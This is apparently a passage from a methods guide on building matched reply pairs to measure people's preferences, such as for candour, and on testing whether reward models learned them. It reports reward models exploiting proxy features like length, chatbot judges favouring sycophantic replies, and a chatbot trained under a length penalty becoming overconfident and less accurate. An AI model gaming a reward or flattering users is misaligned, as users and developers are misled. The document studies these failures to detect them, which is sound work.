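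Some values interact so strongly that holding one fixed changes what the other means. A candid reply with no warmth may come across as blunt. If a designer matches both replies at a low level of warmth, the answers show how much people want blunt candour, which may be much less than they want candour from someone who seems to care. Similarly, a kind reply that hides bad news may strike people as flattery.

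Hosking and colleagues found that people struggled to judge faults separately, and suggested more precise instructions, several examples and trained annotators. Those would help if people were confusing two distinct qualities, but not if the qualities depend on each other. The two-by-two test gives some evidence of which is true. If candour has the same value at low and high warmth, the two can be separated for practical purposes. If candour is welcome only in warm replies, the designer should measure it there and describe the result as the value of candour in a warm reply.

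There may be no rate at which people would trade other values. Slovic quotes the psychologist David Krantz, who suggests that people have many incommensurable goals and may have nothing to maximise. Persson and colleagues note that many people treat health as a sacred value and are reluctant to trade it away, whatever the benefit. Someone might likewise reject a false statement in a medical reply, however much it shortened the reply.

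In a balancing study, this person would choose the true reply at every length. The designer would learn only that any balance point lies beyond the longest reply tested. The person might give truth a very large weight, or might refuse to trade it for brevity at all. With a large weight, saving enough words would eventually justify a falsehood, so a designer who finds this pattern should ask people directly whether any saving would be enough. If they say no, the AI system should treat truth as a requirement and use exchange rates only to choose among true replies.

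## Testing whether the answers isolate the value

A designer usually fits a reward model to most of the collected answers and checks how well it predicts the rest. The held-out pairs contain the same correlations as the training pairs, so a reward model that has learned the wrong feature can still score well.

### High accuracy and poor behaviour

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) shows how badly this can go wrong in three simulated robot tasks: reaching a target with a jointed arm, feeding a patient with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a patient's arm. The researchers used a known formula, the true reward, to decide which of two movements was better, and trained reward models on 52,326 of these comparisons. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

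| Task | Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | Success, robot trained on learned reward | Success, robot trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In every task, the robot had learned a reward that scored the bad behaviour higher than the good. In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded movements approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour moving the spoon in that direction rather than getting it close to the mouth, so the robot carried the spoon past the patient's face and behind the head.

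The reaching arm folded up and spun because the reward model put a small positive weight on speed, since fast movement had gone with high reward slightly more often than not. A small wrong weight hardly affects predictions for ordinary pairs, but a system trained to maximise the reward can push the feature far beyond its usual range. Suppose a reward model gives candour its correct weight of 1 but also adds 0.05 for every fifty words. The error is negligible on the cataract pairs, but a chatbot that writes 2,000 extra words gains 2 points, twice what it would gain from admitting that surgeons disagree.

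Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Distractor features: the reaching arm did better as they removed inputs that had no effect on the true reward, such as joint speeds. This didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the reward model needed.
- Noise: simulated people who made random errors mislabelled only about 3% of pairs. Test accuracy stayed high, but the robots' performance fell sharply.
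- Partial observation: when the reward model could not detect the food, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it.

More data raised the success rate for feeding from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 60.3% with the full set, but barely helped with the other tasks. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers added comparisons of the robot's latest behaviour over 50 rounds of training. Test error stayed very low, but performance stayed poor.

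Test pairs therefore have to break the correlations in the training data. For feeding, a pair would compare a spoon just in front of the mouth with one well behind the head. ReCouPLe did something similar by swapping the colours of its cubes. A designer can apply the same principle to people's answers before fitting any reward model.

### Scoring the finished pairs blind

The first check is to have judges score the finished replies, which requires no preference answers. The correlation audit covered the source material, but matching and rewriting may have introduced new differences. Judges see one reply at a time, in random order, without knowing which pair it belongs to. For (1, 0) pairs, the candour scores should differ by about one statement and all the other scores by about zero. The designer should look at individual pairs as well as the average, because a pair with a warmer candid reply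 and a pair with a colder one would cancel out in the average.

Judges can miss small habits of style that recur across many pairs. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a test of whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, checks for these with simple classifiers. One uses only the frequencies of 150 common function words, and another uses only features such as reply length, sentence length and punctuation. If either can distinguish the preferred replies from the others, a reward model could also do so from style alone. A designer studying candour should delete the statement of disagreement and its matching filler before running such a test, because the classifier may otherwise just detect the difference the designer put there.

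Some features cannot be scored from the reply alone. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) gives the example of sycophancy. Praise may be deserved, so counting compliments does not show whether a chatbot is telling the user what they want to hear. The paper's remedy is to remove signs of the user's opinion from the request, get a new reply and see whether the judgement changes. A designer who wants to match two replies on sycophancy would need a comparison like this for each.

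Blind scoring also misses any feature that isn't on the scoring sheet, and it doesn't show what people respond to. The next two checks use people's choices.

### Reversing the target and changing the confound alone

Suppose an earlier dataset used the (1, 1) pair, in which reply A was both more candid and longer. To find out which difference mattered, the designer can move the statement of disagreement to reply B while keeping A fifty words longer. The designer can also make the two replies equally candid, so that they differ only in length.

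| Difference in (candour, length) | Mira chooses A | Tom chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Original (1, 1) | 62% | 62% |
| Candour reversed (−1, 1) | 18% | 62% |
| Length alone (0, 1) | 38% | 62% |

When the other reply becomes the candid one, Mira switches to it, while Tom keeps choosing the longer one. The gap between 62% and 18% is so large that about 20 answers to each pair would usually be enough to detect it.

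The reversal can still mislead if something else changes along with the statement. If saying that surgeons disagree also makes a reply sound kinder, the reversal also switches which reply is kinder, and someone who cares only about kindness will answer as Mira does. As when building the pairs, the designer should add the statement to some replies and remove it from others. *RewardExplainer* (2026), which generates explanations of reward models' scores, has a similarly strict measure that counts a success only when adding a feature and removing it both change the score as predicted.

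When two answers differ only in the confound, here length, people who don't care about length should choose each one about equally often. If the split is uneven, matched pairs are still valid, but any remaining difference in length would distort the estimate for candour, so pairs with unequal lengths need a correction.

### How many answers an even split requires

Suppose the designer asks people about the length-only pair and wants to tell an even split from Tom's 62%. The usual standard is to accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and to want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The values 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula come from those two choices:

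answers needed = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.62 × 0.38))² / (0.62 − 0.5)²

The numerator is 1.93 and the denominator is 0.0144, so the designer needs about 134 answers. If people have no preference, the number choosing the longer reply will usually fall between 56 and 78. A count of 79 or more suggests that they prefer longer replies, and 55 or fewer that they prefer shorter ones. With only 50 answers, the test would miss a true share of 62% more than half the time, so a result of "no significant difference" would be very weak evidence that people have no preference.

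Even 134 answers are too few to establish that people split almost equally between the two replies. If half choose each reply, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 41.5% to 58.5%. Narrowing it to five percentage points on either side takes about 385 answers. These figures assume that each answer comes from a different person.

An even split can also hide opposite preferences. If half the people are like Mira and half are like Tom, the longer reply wins 50% of the time. Asking each person ten length-only questions can reveal this. The number of longer replies each person chose would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 if everyone were indifferent, and about 2.0 in the mixed group.

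### Repeating the pair on new backgrounds

The designer should also repeat the pair on other topics, with different wording and filler. Comparing the results from two topics takes more answers than comparing one topic's result with 50%. Distinguishing 62% on one topic from 50% on another takes about 270 answers per topic, although fewer may be enough if the same people answer both.

The results for each background matter more than the average, because an average can hide a bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) tested a published correction for length on five reward models. Across all the replies to a set of general requests, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But among replies to the same request, the four strongest models now tended to reward shorter ones more, and for three of those models the correlation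 was larger in magnitude than before the correction.

This check covers only the backgrounds the designer tries. Ten medical questions all about recovery times are closer to one background than to ten.

### Comparing reasons with choices

If people choose the candid reply in a matched pair, many of them should be able to say they chose it because it admitted disagreement. If they mention kindness or detail instead, the designer may have missed another difference between the replies. But people's stated reasons are weaker evidence than their choices.

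People tend to describe their impressions of a text rather than the details that produced them. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset. They had said how much they valued seven qualities, such as factuality, and then rated chatbot replies. People who gave a quality high priority tended to favour replies from chatbots that others saw as strong on it, but not replies that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture it. The text measures may have been poor, so this doesn't prove that people lack insight into their own preferences. Concrete comments were more informative. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity in written feedback, including feedback on previous conversations.

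"It was more honest" may be a sincere reason but give the designer little help. It is better to ask which reply said that surgeons disagree, and whether that affected the choice.

The other problem is that people can justify a choice they never made. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people chose between pairs of chatbot replies and explained some of their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected reply as the one they had picked, and 91% of the time they did not object. Some praised details that appeared only in the rejected reply, while others gave reasons that matched their original choice. Many may have had only weak preferences, and they could not see the two replies together while explaining. A designer should keep both replies on the screen with the chosen one marked.

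People may also list too many reasons. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) found that some participants who relied on very few features named relatively more as relevant. So if someone says length mattered, the designer should check their answers to the length-only pairs before concluding that it did.

Dropping people whose reasons or repeated answers don't agree with their choices can change the result. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* left out the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. The designer should report the estimates both with and without such people.

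### Testing reward models one feature at a time

Once people's answers pass these checks, the designer still has to test whether the reward model learned the right thing from them, and can use the same pairs to do so. The model's preference for more candour should be about as strong as people's, and its preference for length should also match theirs, even if theirs isn't zero.

Bharadwaj and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had a language model write two replies to each that differed mainly in that feature, using RATE's double rewriting to limit side effects. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice became the standard. Four reward models picked the longer reply 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They picked the reply with more jargon 47.5% of the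 time, compared with 20.9% for people. On list formatting, the models and people mostly agreed.

The models were wrong about jargon because people disliked it and the models barely did. Without people's answers, the models' figure of 47.5% would have looked fine, because it is close to an even split. Chatbots used as judges had a different fault, choosing the more sycophantic reply about 75–85% of the time, while people split roughly evenly.

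Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on new pairs in which the losing reply had more of the unwanted feature. Before retraining, the models and people differed by an average of 20.5 percentage points in how often they chose the altered reply. Afterward, the average difference was 10.0 points. Disagreement with people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%, and it rose slightly for sycophancy and list formatting. Many of the changes for individual features are uncertain because each feature had only about 100 pairs. For length, the 95% confidence interval for the change in disagreement runs from an 18-point fall to an 11-point rise. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance would explain.

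*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions with known answers, to hold correctness fixed. One test compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…". All five models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it was hedged. Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at scoring them above wrong ones by an average of 22.6%. A model with this fault could easily score the candid cataract reply too low, although that reply reports disagreement among surgeons rather than doubt about one's own knowledge.

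The same study found that efforts to remove a bias can reverse it. An older model favoured long answers to maths problems, while several newer ones, trained on data chosen to avoid this bias, were less likely to pick a correct answer when it was wordy. The models also remained sycophantic, favouring a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time on questions they had ranked correctly without it.

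Other tests set a confound against the right answer. *RM-Bench* (2024) takes a correct and an incorrect reply and has a language model rewrite each in plainer styles. In its hard pairs, the incorrect reply is longer or has more formatting. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that relies on style does well on the easy pairs, where style and correctness agree, and badly on the hard ones. In 2024, a leading reward model got 46.6% of the hard pairs right, which is worse than guessing.

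More recent results are only a little better. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on the hard pairs. The models averaged 52.5%, ranging from 45% to 60%. On a second set, built from real chatbot comparisons in which people's choices conflicted with style, the average was 33%. Some of those choices were probably careless, so a perfect score isn't a realistic target. Liu and colleagues then edited each model's final layer to reduce its reliance on features such as length and confidence, which raised the two averages to 60.8% and about 51%.

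A designer can run the test with less work by changing only the style of the winning reply. *DynaCF* (2026) neutralises that reply's formatting, wordiness or tone, leaves the losing reply alone and checks whether the reward model now scores the losing reply higher. If it often does, the original wins depended on style.

Accuracy can also stay high when some answers are bad. Wu trained reward models after swapping the winner and loser in some training pairs. With 10% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. For the smaller of two models, the average gap between the scores of winning and losing replies halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. Designers should therefore track the size of this gap as well as which reply scores higher.

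### What tests on fixed pairs miss

All these tests use replies that already exist, but a chatbot trained on the reward model will write new ones. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the testers know the true reward of every reply. For the proof, they constructed four cases that differ only in the chatbot the developer starts with. The test results are identical, but the outcomes after training differ.

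They also produced the problem in practice by training a small chatbot with a reward model and subtracting a penalty for each extra token (a word or part of a word). Average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Neither changed when they trained it without the penalty. Multiple-choice accuracy stayed the same throughout, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the damage. One plausible explanation is that hedging takes extra words, so a length penalty discourages it. This side effect would be especially harmful in a study of candour.

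The remedy is to use the reward model and measure the results. In the version that takes the least compute, a chatbot writes many replies to each question and the designer keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The designer then rates these top-scoring replies for candour, accuracy and every known confound, and compares them with those selected using the uncorrected reward model. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different chatbots and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published corrections, and none came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than just moved it. This check can still miss a bias that has moved to a feature nobody measured, so reading a sample of the top-scoring replies is a sensible precaution.

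### Symptoms, causes and repairs

| Symptom | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Blind judges find that the candid replies are also warmer | Rewriting changed a second feature | Rewrite the sentence, or make the plain reply warmer in half the pairs |
| A style-only classifier can pick out the candid replies | One writer or language model left a recurring habit | Put both replies through the same rewriting and use several writers |
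| People stay with the longer reply when candour changes sides | They care more about length, or they missed the statement | Ask which reply admitted disagreement; if most can tell, accept the result |
| Choices are uneven when only length differs | People like or dislike length | Match length closely, or estimate its weight and correct for it |
| The group splits evenly, but individuals lean one way | People have opposite preferences | Estimate weights for each person or group |
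| The candid reply wins on medical topics only | The value of candour depends on the topic | Limit the conclusion to medicine, or fit separate weights |
| People's reasons mention something the pair was meant to hold equal | The match failed, or the reason describes a general impression | Score the pair again and ask about specific sentences |
| The reward model predicts ordinary pairs well but fails on reversed ones | Candour and length rose together in the training pairs | Collect answers to reversed pairs and retrain |
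| The reward model dislikes length more than people do | An earlier correction went too far | Weaken the correction until the model matches people on length-only pairs |
| The reward model passes every pair test, but the chatbot becomes overconfident | Training pushed the chatbot towards another feature | Add contrast pairs for confidence, retrain and test newly written replies |
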